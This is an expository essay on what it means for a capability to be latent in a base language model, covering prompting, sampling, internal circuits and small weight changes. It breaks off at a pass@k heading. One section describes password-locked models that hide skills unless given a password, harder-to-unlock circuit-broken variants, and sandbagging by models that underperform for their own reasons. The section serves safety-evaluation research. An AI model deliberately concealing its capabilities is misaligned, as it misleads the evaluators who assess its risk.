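# Senses in which a capability can be latent in a base language model

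## The claim that fine-tuning brings out what pretraining taught

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next in a text. In pretraining, developers adjust the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, on trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code until it predicts the next token well. In fine-tuning, they train it further on a much smaller set of material chosen for a purpose, such as following instructions or solving mathematics problems. Fine-tuning can improve performance a great deal, and researchers often explain the gain by saying that it "elicited", "activated" or "unlocked" a capability the model already had from pretraining, usually called a latent capability.

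A base model is a language model that has been pretrained but not fine-tuned. It continues whatever text it is given. After a mathematics problem, it may write a solution, but it may also write another problem or a forum user's complaint about the first, because all of these follow mathematics problems on the web. One wrong continuation is therefore weak evidence of what the model could do. Many models that researchers fine-tune are not base models, because their developers have already trained them to follow instructions, and perhaps on mathematics too. A capability found in such a model need not come from pretraining.

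Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example answers. For a prompt $x$ and an example answer $y$, it lowers the quantity

$$-\log p_\theta(y \mid x),$$

averaged over the examples, where $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives to the answer. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, point out that nothing in this formula depends on where the answers come from. People may have written them, the model itself may have produced them before a filter removed the bad ones, or a stronger model may have supplied them.

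Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model only on its own attempts at a problem, instead of on example answers. The model writes several attempts, a program checks each final result against the known one, and training raises the probability of the attempts that passed. If none of them is correct, there is no correct attempt to reinforce.

A reasoning trace is a written-out solution, often thousands of tokens long, that includes the intermediate steps, the checks and sometimes the false starts. Developers often collect traces from a stronger model and use them as the example answers in SFT. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) says in the same passage that such tuning serves to "activate" an ability and that it lets the model "internalize" patterns of reasoning. Activating an ability means switching on something already there, while internalizing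 a pattern means taking it in from outside. Much of the literature mixes the two descriptions in this way.

### From "unlocks" to "latent"

Talk of "unlocking" capabilities goes back at least to January 2022, when OpenAI released InstructGPT, a set of models made by fine-tuning its base model GPT-3 with human feedback. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) suggested that this process "unlocks" capabilities that GPT-3 already had but that users struggled to reach by prompting. The argument was that fine-tuning had used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining, so it could not have taught the model much. Later versions of the claim mostly use the same reasoning, that if a small input had a large effect, most of what produced the effect must already have been in the model.

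In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) stated this idea as the superficial alignment hypothesis. "A model's knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", they wrote, while alignment (the training that turns a base model into an assistant) teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used" with users. They reasoned that if alignment is largely a matter of style, a small set of examples should be enough. To test this, they fine-tuned a base model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 prompts and answers, about 750 of them from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow. On 300 test prompts, human raters found the resulting answers as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases. But the prompts were requests for things like advice and trip plans, where format and tone count for a lot, and the claim about style could hold even if the broader claim about capabilities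 is false.

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested the hypothesis on tasks with right answers. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama and Mistral families on growing sets of examples and sorted the mistakes by type. Formatting mistakes stopped falling after about 100 examples, while reasoning mistakes kept falling as the examples ran into the thousands. In one comparison, they trained the same 8-billion-parameter base model on either the LIMA set or 1,000 worked mathematics problems. The LIMA version scored 14.7% on GSM8K, a test of grade-school word problems, and the mathematics version scored 46.5%. But GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the LIMA version's replies to the same problems 84.4% of the time, so preference ratings can miss a large difference in problem solving. Raghavendra and colleagues concluded that the hypothesis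 is "at best, an over-simplification".

In 2025 researchers extended the claim to reasoning. Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on 817 reasoning traces and argued in *LIMO* that reasoning capabilities are "already latent" in pretrained models, so the task shifts from training to elicitation. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an instruction-tuned model on 1,000 traces and hypothesized that the ability was "already present" and that fine-tuning "just activates it". Both papers cite LIMA as the precedent. Around the same time, an essay in the newsletter Interconnects, *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, extended the view to reinforcement learning. It argues that a model that seems to learn new behaviors from a few thousand problems is mostly reinforcing old ones. The essay rejects the word "superficial" because the changes in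 performance are large, and it concedes that post-training can teach new skills. But it adds that it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new, and often safer to assume that the model met it in pretraining. That is a sensible working assumption, though it puts the burden of proof on those who claim a skill is new.

The dissertation *Continually self-improving AI* (Yang, 2026), by a lead author on s1, makes the claim without the hedge: "A model cannot possibly acquire mathematical knowledge from 1,000 questions", so the capability must have been latent in the weights. The premise is plausible if mathematical knowledge means definitions, theorems and standard techniques, but the conclusion is about capability, which involves more than these. A student may know every theorem a problem needs and still not know to try small cases or check an answer before handing it in, and a thousand long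 worked solutions contain many examples of both habits. The argument from quantity makes it unlikely that fine-tuning supplied the whole capability, but doesn't establish in what form the rest was already present.

### What "knowledge" and "capabilities" leave open

Zhou and colleagues define neither word. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) trace two kinds of confusion to this gap in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. First, supporters of the hypothesis variously cite evidence that a model can be adapted with a few examples, with changes to a few of its parameters, or with a well-chosen prompt and no training at all. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, which followed LIMA within the year, provides the last kind of evidence, since it adapts base models by putting examples in the prompt. It isn't obvious that these three kinds of evidence concern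 the same thing. Second, critics supply their own definitions. Raghavendra and colleagues take the hypothesis to imply that performance on a task should level off after a few examples, but a defender can reply that a capability may be present and still take thousands of examples to bring out fully. Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose measuring the length of the shortest program that can adapt the model to a task.

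The philosophers Harding and Sharadin observe in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that researchers had not examined what it means for a model to have a capability, even though evaluating capabilities has become a government-funded field. The hypothesis that capabilities come almost entirely from pretraining also remains in use, sometimes for nearly opposite purposes. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) uses it to support an account in which a little SFT teaches a base model the form of an answer and reinforcement learning then improves the reasoning. On that account, a good part of the reasoning improves after pretraining, which fits poorly with the hypothesis.

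At least four different claims go under the word "latent". Each asserts that something exists, and they differ in what that something is.

- In the prompt sense, a capability is latent if there is some prompt under which the model, with its weights unchanged, shows it.
- In the sampling sense, a capability is latent if the unchanged model, sampled repeatedly under an ordinary prompt, shows it with a probability large enough to matter at a stated number of samples.
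- In the circuit sense, a capability is latent if there are internal parts of the model, such as groups of units that carry out a step of the computation, which the behavior can reuse.
- In the weight-space sense, a capability is latent if there is a change to the weights, small by a stated measure or easy to find by a stated method, after which the model shows it.

Individual papers tend to adopt one of these, or something close to it, without mentioning the others. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls a capability latent if prompting or steering (altering a model's internal activity while it runs) can elicit it, and absent if the model needs training to acquire it. By that standard, the gains from reasoning traces would count as latent only if someone could reproduce them without training, but the 2025 papers don't use the word that way. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts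 a problem as out of reach when the model's chance of solving it is below a vanishingly small threshold, and as feasible when that chance is above a fixed threshold. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the elicitation view as dominant and gathers evidence for it from inside the network, such as findings that SFT sharpens attention to the words of an instruction but does not move the places where the model stores facts. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* frames the question in terms of weights, asking how few parameters one has to train to close the gap to full fine-tuning.

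### One problem, four conditions

A problem from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, can serve as a test case. Muennighoff and colleagues include it among their examples. Alice and Bob take turns removing either 1 or 4 tokens from a stack of $n$. Alice goes first, and whoever takes the last token wins. For how many positive values of $n$ up to 2024 can Bob force a win? Working up from small stacks shows that the player to move loses exactly when $n$ leaves a remainder of 0 or 2 on division by 5. There are 404 values with remainder 0 and 405 with remainder 2, so the answer is 809. Suppose a model gets this problem wrong when asked once, then gets it right after fine-tuning on a few hundred reasoning traces from other problems.

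The capability was latent in the prompt sense only if some text, placed before the problem, would have led the original model to 809. That text might have been a worked example of a different game, or just an instruction to tabulate small cases. Nobody needs to have found it, and the definition does not specify how much help it may contain.

In the sampling sense, a capability is latent if the original model, given an ordinary prompt, produces a correct solution at least about once in, say, 100 attempts. The reasoning must be correct as well as the final number, because every AIME answer is an integer from 0 to 999 and a blind guess succeeds about once in a thousand tries. If the original model reached 809 by sound steps in 1 attempt out of 50, its failure on a single try was unsurprising.

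The capability would be latent in the circuit sense if the original model contained parts that do some of the work and the fine-tuned model could use them to solve the problem. Such parts might keep track of whose turn it is, detect that a sequence repeats, or handle remainders on division by 5. The original model could meet this condition and still fail the problem a million times in a row, because nothing in it combines the parts.

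In the weight-space sense, finally, a capability is latent if the fine-tuned model is close to the original or takes little effort to reach from it. The fine-tuning might have changed only a few thousand weights, or it might have changed all of them but needed only minutes of training. Either fact would make the capability latent by some measure of smallness, and the two measures can disagree. The example already includes a successful fine-tuning on a few hundred traces. Anyone who counts that as an easily found change can conclude without further experiment that the capability is latent in this sense, but learns nothing from it about the original model's attempts or its parts.

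### Elicitation, teaching and what depends on the difference

Elicitation means bringing out a capability that the model had, and teaching means adding one that it lacked. The contrast is only as clear as the sense of "had". It also does not line up with the names of training methods, though people often speak of SFT as imitation and of reinforcement learning as discovery. Li and Liu show why with a common form of reinforcement learning, which maximizes reward minus a penalty, weighted by a number $\beta$, for drifting from the starting model. If $p_0(y \mid x)$ is the starting model's probability of an answer and $R(x,y)$ its reward, the ideal result of training is

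$$q^*(y \mid x) \propto p_0(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Training thus multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that depends on its reward. With a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for the rest, the odds of a correct answer grow by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.1$ this is about 22,000, enough to raise a correct answer from 1 chance in 10,000 to roughly 69%. On a benchmark this would look like a new ability, although training would only have reweighted answers the model could already give. SFT can teach more than its reputation suggests if the example answers come from a stronger model and contain solutions that the trained model would practically never have written. So a gain after either kind of training does not show whether the model learned something new or only became more likely to give answers it could already give.

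Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, stress that before training, a latent capability and an absent one may produce the same score, including zero. This complicates safety testing, where evaluators often have to decide what a failure shows. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, note that people have repeatedly elicited capabilities that nobody had seen in a model, sometimes long after its release. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes prompting a model trained to be helpful from fine-tuning it on the dangerous task. Failure under many prompts is evidence that prompting cannot elicit the capability, but it is much weaker evidence about what an hour of fine-tuning would do. The senses also differ in what an outsider needs to use the capability.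 A working prompt can be copied freely, rare successes require many samples and some way of recognizing the good one, and a weight change requires access to the weights or to a fine-tuning service. For reusable parts, the requirement is unclear, since their presence alone does not show how much training it takes to connect them. Predictions about further training depend on the same distinctions. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that reinforcement learning can amplify complete solutions that the model already samples occasionally, whereas a model that has only the component skills may never earn a reward. In experiments with three small models on synthetic tasks, some versions that performed every component step reliably still failed to improve under reinforcement learning, because their attempts never included a complete solution. After a modest amount of supervised training on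 how to combine the steps, complete solutions appeared, and reinforcement learning then produced substantial gains.

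## Some prompt makes the model do it

Taken literally, the prompt sense is very easy to satisfy, because only one of all possible prompts has to work. How much it means to call a capability latent in this sense depends on what score counts as success and whether the prompt may change from one question to the next.

### One prompt for the whole task

Suppose a task consists of questions $x$ from a distribution $D$, and a grader $s$ gives each output a score from 0 to 1. Write $M(p,x)$ for what the unchanged model produces when the prompt $p$ comes before the question. The capability is latent in the prompt sense, at score $\tau$, if

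$$\text{there is a } p \text{ such that } \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[s(x,M(p,x))\big]\ge\tau.$$

The same prompt must work for every question. In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) also put a single text before all the questions in a task, which they note is standard practice. The condition is much weaker if the prompt can depend on the question, so that for every question $x$ some prompt $p_x$ produces a correct answer.

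To see the difference, suppose a test presents numbers, half of them prime, to a model that can't identify primes but will repeat any word on request. The prompt "Answer yes" works for 7 and "Answer no" works for 9, so every number has a prompt that produces the right answer, and the model meets the weaker condition. But either prompt alone scores 50% over the whole test. Now suppose a second model can divide but doesn't do so on this test unprompted. The prompt "Divide by 2, 3, 5 and so on up to the square root, and write down each remainder" might raise its score to 95%, including on numbers the prompt's writer never considered. Similarly, for the token game from the 2024 AIME, an instruction to tabulate small cases could help with many games, whereas "The answer is 809" works only for that one problem.

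The definition averages over all of $D$, but an experiment has a finite test, and someone who has seen the test can write all the answers into a single prompt. Researchers therefore have to choose the prompt before they see the test questions. Some methods instead fix a rule for choosing the prompt. For example, a program may look up the most similar solved questions in a database and paste them into the prompt. This is legitimate, but the database is then part of what produced the answer.

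### Finding the prompt

Researchers can write instructions or put worked examples before the question (in-context learning). They can also use a program to search for a prompt by repeatedly swapping tokens, testing the results and keeping the best. The greedy coordinate gradient method, for instance, uses the model's gradients to select promising swaps to test.

One working prompt shows that a model has the capability in this sense, however the prompt was found, but a hundred failed prompts don't rule it out, because there are so many others. With a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, there are about $10^{48}$ prompts of ten tokens. Yu and colleagues proved that deciding whether a prompt of reasonable length exists for a given transformer (the network design behind most language models) and a given task is NP-complete, even when the task has only one question. This means that no known method solves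 every case efficiently. Their proof uses specially built transformers that encode logic puzzles, so it doesn't show that prompts for real models are hard to find. It does make a fast, general test for the absence of a working prompt unlikely.

### URIAL: three examples in place of fine-tuning

The best-known experiment of this kind is URIAL, which Lin and colleagues introduced in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* in December 2023. They began by comparing base models with their fine-tuned versions. A fine-tuned chat model wrote an answer, and they checked how the base model ranked each token that the chat model had chosen. On average over 1,000 examples, the base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. Most of the disagreements were over stylistic words, such as "Thank" and "However". Lin and colleagues took this as direct support for the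 superficial alignment hypothesis. But the agreement is evidence only for the weaker condition, because at every position the base model was continuing text that the chat model had written, which amounts to a different and very helpful prompt for each question.

URIAL meets the stronger one. It is a fixed 1,011-token text with general instructions for an assistant and three questions with carefully styled answers. Each answer first engages with the question, then makes its points in order and ends with a summary. Lin and colleagues put this text before 1,000 varied instructions and had OpenAI's models grade the replies from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness and factual accuracy. The base model Mistral-7B averaged 4.63 with URIAL, against 4.44 for its fine-tuned version. Llama-2-70b averaged 4.74, against 4.67 for a version that had also gone through reinforcement learning from human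 feedback. The smaller Llama-2-7b rose from 2.90 with a bare template to 4.33, slightly below its chat version's 4.47. The fixed, carefully styled examples also worked better than examples matched to each question. Llama-2-7b averaged only 3.72 when the researchers instead retrieved similar examples from a database of 800,000. URIAL remained weak on code and mathematics, and Lin and colleagues wrote that such tasks may still need fine-tuning.

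In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested URIAL on more models. They compared each prompted base model with the developer's fine-tuned version on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10.

| Model | Turn 1: base with URIAL | Turn 1: fine-tuned | Turn 2: base with URIAL | Turn 2: fine-tuned |
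|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

Prompting beat fine-tuning on the first turn only for Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Llama-2-70B, both of which Lin and colleagues had used in the original study. Newer models scored well below their fine-tuned versions when prompted, especially on the second turn. Part of that second-turn gap came from the prompt, whose examples all stopped after one exchange. When Zhao and colleagues extended the examples to two turns, Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score rose from 5.31 to 6.44. A low score under one prompt can therefore result from the prompt itself.

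They also found that the prompt helped less than had been thought. Lin and colleagues had always taken the model's most probable next token and penalized repetition. With those settings and no examples, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first turn, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. The examples seem to have added mostly style. Llama-3.1-8B scored 6.83 when shown the three answers without their questions, almost as good as with the complete examples, but only 4.48 when shown the questions without the answers.

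Better prompts narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Adding randomly chosen high-quality examples stopped helping somewhere between 10 and 30 examples. Searching 100 candidates for the best fourth example raised Llama-3.1-8B's MT-Bench score from 6.95 to 7.61, and two more rounds raised it to 7.81. But the search had selected examples by MT-Bench score, and the gains were less consistent on AlpacaEval 2.0, where the first added example lowered Mistral-7B-v0.2's score.

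The fairest comparison gives prompting and fine-tuning the same examples. On the first turn, the two were nearly equal for Mistral-7B-v0.2 up to about 50 examples, after which fine-tuning did better. For Llama-3.1-8B, prompting with 20 to 30 examples did about as well as fine-tuning on 2,000 to 4,000. So base models have much of the behavior of a single-turn assistant in the prompt sense, at a score of 7 or somewhat more on this scale. The official versions score 1 or 2 points higher, which could be because they learned something in their much heavier training or because nobody has found the right prompt for the base models. These experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations. They also provide little evidence about long mathematical reasoning, which neither MT-Bench nor the three styled answers were meant to test.

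### When everything is latent

URIAL failed to elicit some capabilities, so the prompt sense is not trivial in practice, at least with prompts of that kind. But the definition allows any prompt, including nonsensical ones. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) tested what arbitrary prompts can do. They took 5,000 snippets of Wikipedia text, each 8 to 32 tokens long, and searched for prompts of up to ten tokens that, placed before the snippet, would make a chosen token the model's top prediction. The search succeeded more than 97% of the time when the chosen token was the one that actually came next in the article. When the token was picked uniformly from the model's whole ranking, where most tokens are absurd continuations, the search succeeded 46% of the time on Falcon-7b. Some of the least likely tokens needed four prompt tokens or fewer. The true rates could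 be higher, because the search may have missed prompts that work.

This is the weaker condition, since each snippet gets its own prompt. If a multiple-choice test accepts a single letter as the answer, this kind of search could probably find a prompt that produces the right letter for nearly every question, and it could also find prompts that produce the wrong letters. Bhargava and colleagues studied only single-token outputs, so their percentages don't apply to a written-out proof.

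Even if one prompt must work for the whole task, a model can have every computable skill latent in it by the definition above. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) proves that there is a single finite-size transformer that can compute any computable function when given the right prompt for that function. This transformer is built to work like a computer, so the prompt can serve as its program.

Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, removed even the special construction. Their network has one layer and random weights, and no one has trained it on anything. They steer it with a soft prompt, a series of freely chosen vectors that take the place of the vectors for ordinary tokens. The method exploits a likeness between attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different positions, and an old statistical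 technique that predicts a value by averaging known values at nearby points:

$$\hat f(x)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2/2h^2}\,y_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2/2h^2}}.$$

Here $y_i$ is the known value at the point $x_i$, and $h$ sets how fast a point's influence fades with distance. Attention is also a weighted average with exponential weights. Given almost any random model weights, Hsu and Lai can solve for $n$ prompt vectors that make the two averages nearly agree. For any reasonably smooth (Hölder continuous) function, the error shrinks as $n$ grows. The prompt doesn't depend on the question $x$, so it meets the single-prompt condition.

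If a prompt that encodes a tide table makes a random network predict the tides at Dover, that doesn't mean the network had latent knowledge of them. The knowledge is in the table, and the network only provides a way to look it up, which is sufficient if the table is long enough.

*Eliciting Fine-Tuned Transformer Capabilities via Inference-Time Techniques* (Sharma, 2025) argues for a similar result about base models, that a base model prompted with the fine-tuning data can approximate the fine-tuned model as closely as one likes. The proof assumes unlimited context and relies on the Turing completeness of transformers, which means that for any computation, there are weights that let a transformer carry it out. This doesn't imply that a particular pretrained model has suitable weights, which is the point in dispute.

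### What a prompt cannot change

For a given set of weights, there are limits to what a prompt can make the model do. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) begins with a counting argument. A vocabulary of $V$ tokens gives $V$ one-token prompts but $V^V$ ways to assign a one-token answer to every one-token question, so most of these assignments have no one-token prompt, whatever the model. This argument applies only to discrete tokens. A single soft-prompt vector can encode a whole assignment, with one coordinate for the answer to each question, and Petrov and colleagues construct a transformer that reads it out.

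Their main result concerns prefixes, which are freely chosen vectors inserted at every layer and so at least as powerful as any prompt. Let $A_{ij}$ be the share of attention that position $i$ gives to position $j$ of the question, and $t_i$ the resulting output. If a one-vector prefix $s$ draws a share $a_i$ of the attention to itself, then

$$A'_{ij}=(1-a_i)\,A_{ij},\qquad t'_i=a_i\,W_V s+(1-a_i)\,t_i,$$

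where $W_V$ is one of the layer's fixed weight matrices. The prefix scales down all attention to the question by the same factor, so if the model attended twice as much to one word as to another, it still does. The output shifts toward $W_V s$, a direction that doesn't depend on the question. In a demonstration, Petrov and colleagues trained a small transformer to sort numbers in ascending order, for which it learned to look at the smallest numbers first. Fine-tuning all the weights taught it to sort in descending order. A prefix couldn't, because descending order requires looking at the largest numbers first.

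The equations are exact only when the layer's other inputs stay the same, as they do in the first layer. In deeper layers, the prefix has already altered those inputs. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes change the attention patterns of large language models considerably, and more so as they get longer. This can be consistent with the equations, because a prefix that receives most of the attention changes the overall pattern a great deal without changing how the remaining attention is divided among the question's tokens. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) shows another limit of prompting with a small dataset that no prompt can make a fixed one-layer transformer reproduce.

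Petrov and colleagues conclude that prompts can elicit skills from pretraining, and combine some of them, but can't teach a wholly new one. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) reach a similar view in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*. They treat a pretrained model as a Bayesian predictor, which starts with a probability for each task it might face and updates those probabilities on the text it reads. A prompt serves as evidence that can shift probability among tasks that already have some, but it can't add a task whose probability is zero, and some targets can be reached only by changing the model's weights. If that picture is right, a successful prompt does reveal something about pretraining, but it is hard to tell what, because one skill large models learn in pretraining is following written directions, which can describe nearly anything.

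### Would a limit on length help?

The obvious fix is to allow only short prompts, since a short prompt can't contain a large table. Counting supports this, because a vocabulary of $V$ tokens allows at most $V^L$ prompts of length $L$. Yu and colleagues prove that for any model and question, there are long answers that no sufficiently short prompt can elicit.

Limiting a prompt's length helps protect against prompts that fit only the test. To guarantee that a prompt's score will carry over to new questions, whatever the model and the task, the number of test questions has to grow in proportion to the prompt's length. Otherwise one can construct cases in which a prompt succeeds on the test and fails almost everywhere else. By a rough calculation, about 185 questions are enough to estimate the true score of a prompt fixed in advance to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. If someone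 can choose any ten-token prompt after seeing the test, from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the same guarantee requires about 5,400 questions. For a prompt as long as URIAL, it requires more than 500,000. The last two figures come from applying Hoeffding's inequality to all possible prompts at once. Tests in this field are often far smaller. The two AIME papers of 2024 have 30 problems in total, and a prompt could contain all the answers in roughly 100 tokens.

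So a length limit strict enough to exclude an answer key would also exclude URIAL and most sets of worked examples. It still wouldn't exclude short giveaways such as "Bob wins when n leaves remainder 0 or 2 on division by 5", which contains all the difficult part of the solution to the AIME game. The effect of a given number of tokens also varies across models. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) shows that changing one activation function in a specially built transformer greatly reduces the number of prompt tokens needed to approximate a function. For ordinary text, bits are a better unit than tokens, but the remainder rule is short in bits too.

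Yu and colleagues also show that when the answer is much longer than the prompt, the prompt barely changes the average log-probability per token. This doesn't rule out short prompts for long reasoning, because small changes per token can add up to a large effect over a long text. If a prompt adds 0.001 to the log-probability of each token in a trace of 10,000 tokens, the whole trace becomes $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely.

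Limiting what the prompt may contain comes closer to what people mean. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) say that a model has a capability if it shows it under some "reasonable" prompt, one that doesn't itself supply the capability. In their example of translating single words from French, a prompt that tells the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that contains a French–English dictionary is not. Which prompts are reasonable is a matter of judgment, since worked examples always supply something, but one can check a doubtful prompt by testing it on questions that its contents don't settle. For example, a prompt that gives the remainder rule is useless once the players may take 1 or 3 tokens, whereas one that advises tabulating small cases works as well as before.

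### A skill that ordinary prompts miss

The opposite error is to conclude that a capability is absent because every prompt anyone tried has failed. To study this error, Greenblatt and colleagues made models that they knew had the capability. They fine-tuned a strong model on strong answers to prompts that contained a certain password, and on a much weaker model's answers to prompts that didn't. For code, they trained a model with 7 billion parameters to answer like one with 1 billion when the password was missing. The resulting password-locked model looks weak to anyone who doesn't know the password. Its capability is latent in the prompt sense by construction, since the password is a working prompt and supplies no knowledge of programming.

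They then tried to recover the hidden performance by fine-tuning without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as code and mathematics, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of it. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a single letter carries so little information. Demonstrations from one branch of mathematics also recovered performance in the others, and sometimes recovered skills locked behind a different password.

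Recovery was incomplete when the demonstrations were poor. With answers from a weaker model, the locked models did better than that model but stayed below their own level with the password, however many answers they saw. On a task that involved explaining bugs in code, even good reference answers left a large gap. The gap closed when the demonstrations came from the strong model that the locked model had learned to imitate when given the password. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the skill in code. It did worse in mathematics because the locked model was imitating such a weak model that few of its attempts were correct and could be rewarded.

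Hofstätter and colleagues later made the lock harder to undo with a technique called circuit-breaking. On multiple-choice questions, prompting alone still recovered the hidden skill in both the ordinary locked models and the new ones, but steering the models' internal activity did not. On code-writing tasks, only fine-tuning worked on the new models. So prompting can undo the same kind of lock on one task but not another, and a failure to elicit code by prompting is weak evidence that the model can't write it.

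The experiments show that when a skill is present, a few demonstrations usually bring it out, and one can be enough. But a large gain from a few hundred reasoning traces doesn't by itself show that a base model could already reason, because a few demonstrations might also be enough to teach a skill the model lacks. To rule that out, one would have to train models known to lack the skill on the same demonstrations.

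Locked models also differ from base models in ways that make recovery easier. In most of these experiments, training had taught the locked model to perform the whole task well on cue, so it already had a complete routine that a simple condition could trigger. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that skills hidden for other reasons may be less prominent and may depend on context in more complicated ways. They tested one version of this by training very small models from scratch in the locked state, on a toy task that chains simple functions together. These models needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterward by fine-tuning, though the amounts were still small. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) adds that password-locked models may be easier to elicit than models that underperform because of their own goals or reasoning.

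A base model is reasonably similar to a password-locked model when its pretraining text contained complete performances of the skill in a recognizable setting. Short factual answers fit this description because web pages contain many questions followed by good answers, and a prompt that resembles such a page works much like a password. The comparison is doubtful for long reasoning with checks and corrections. The pretraining text may contain many finished proofs but few records of how someone found them, so the model may not have learned a complete routine that a prompt could trigger.

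## The model does it sometimes when sampled

A base model may sometimes produce a long piece of reasoning under an ordinary prompt, even if no prompt reliably gets the model to produce one. In the sampling sense, the capability is latent if this happens often enough to matter. This definition needs a minimum frequency, because almost any text a language model could write has a probability above zero.

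### Why any probability above zero is too weak

At each step, a language model computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The softmax uses exponentials, which are always positive, so every token gets some probability. The probability of a string is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so every string gets some too, including a correct proof of any theorem. This holds even for a network with random weights. A program that picked tokens uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 65,536 would write a given 200-token solution about once in $10^{963}$ attempts. Researchers rarely sample from the full distribution. Top-p sampling, for example, discards the least likely tokens at each step, so a string can have a positive probability under the model and no chance of appearing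 in the experiment.

Li and Liu therefore replace strict support with "accessible support", the behaviors a model can produce within finite budgets for sampling, search and training. Some behaviors appear reliably under ordinary sampling. Others are in the tail of the distribution and appear only after many attempts. Still others are behind a barrier, meaning that the model can reach them only through a series of unlikely intermediate steps. Li and Liu offer accessible support as a diagnostic idea and don't define it by a single formula.

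Fixing a budget makes the idea exact. Let $C_x$ be the set of all correct responses to a question $x$, and add up the probabilities that the unchanged model $p_0$ gives them:

$$P(x)=\sum_{y\in C_x}p_0(y\mid x).$$

At least one of $k$ independent responses is correct with probability $1-(1-P(x))^k$. A correct solution is in the model's effective support at budget $k$ if this probability is at least, say, one half. That requires $P(x)$ to be at least about $0.69/k$, which is 0.7% for 100 attempts and 0.07% for 1,000. Repeated failures only put an upper bound on $P(x)$. If a model fails all 16 attempts, $P(x)$ could still be as high as 17% (with 95% confidence), and after 1,024 failures it could still be 0.3%.

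### A class of answers instead of one trace

The definition adds up the probabilities of a whole class of responses because no single long response is likely. If a model gives each token of a 1,000-token solution a probability of 0.8, the whole solution has a probability of about $10^{-97}$. The model might still solve the problem half the time, writing a different solution each time. So a tiny probability for one reasoning trace, such as a teacher's, is no evidence that the model can't solve the problem.

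Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, deal with this by comparing the model with a reference distribution $\pi$, such as the source of the pretraining text. Their coverage profile is the probability that a response drawn from $\pi$ is at least $N$ times as likely under $\pi$ as under the model $\hat\pi$:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)=\Pr_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}\ge N\right].$$

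A low value is good. Both probabilities may be astronomically small for a long response, but their ratio need not be. Suppose $\pi$ contains only correct solutions to a problem and $\mathrm{Cov}_{100}$ is 20%. The model then gives the solutions that make up the other 80% of $\pi$'s probability more than a hundredth of their probability under $\pi$, so its total probability of a correct solution is more than $0.8/100$, or 0.8%.

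Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is both necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling, which draws $N$ responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. The reference doesn't have to be perfect. If it produces a correct response 10% of the time and $\mathrm{Cov}_{N/10}$ is $\varepsilon$, the error is about $10\varepsilon$. The usual measure of how well a model predicts text is the average log-ratio of the two probabilities. In experiments on a graph-reasoning task, this average grew in proportion to the length of the response, while coverage didn't depend on length. Coverage sometimes got worse during training even as the average log-ratio kept improving, so a model that predicts text better can be less likely to succeed in $N$ attempts. Outside such controlled settings, nobody knows $\pi$, so researchers usually count successes instead.

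### pass@k

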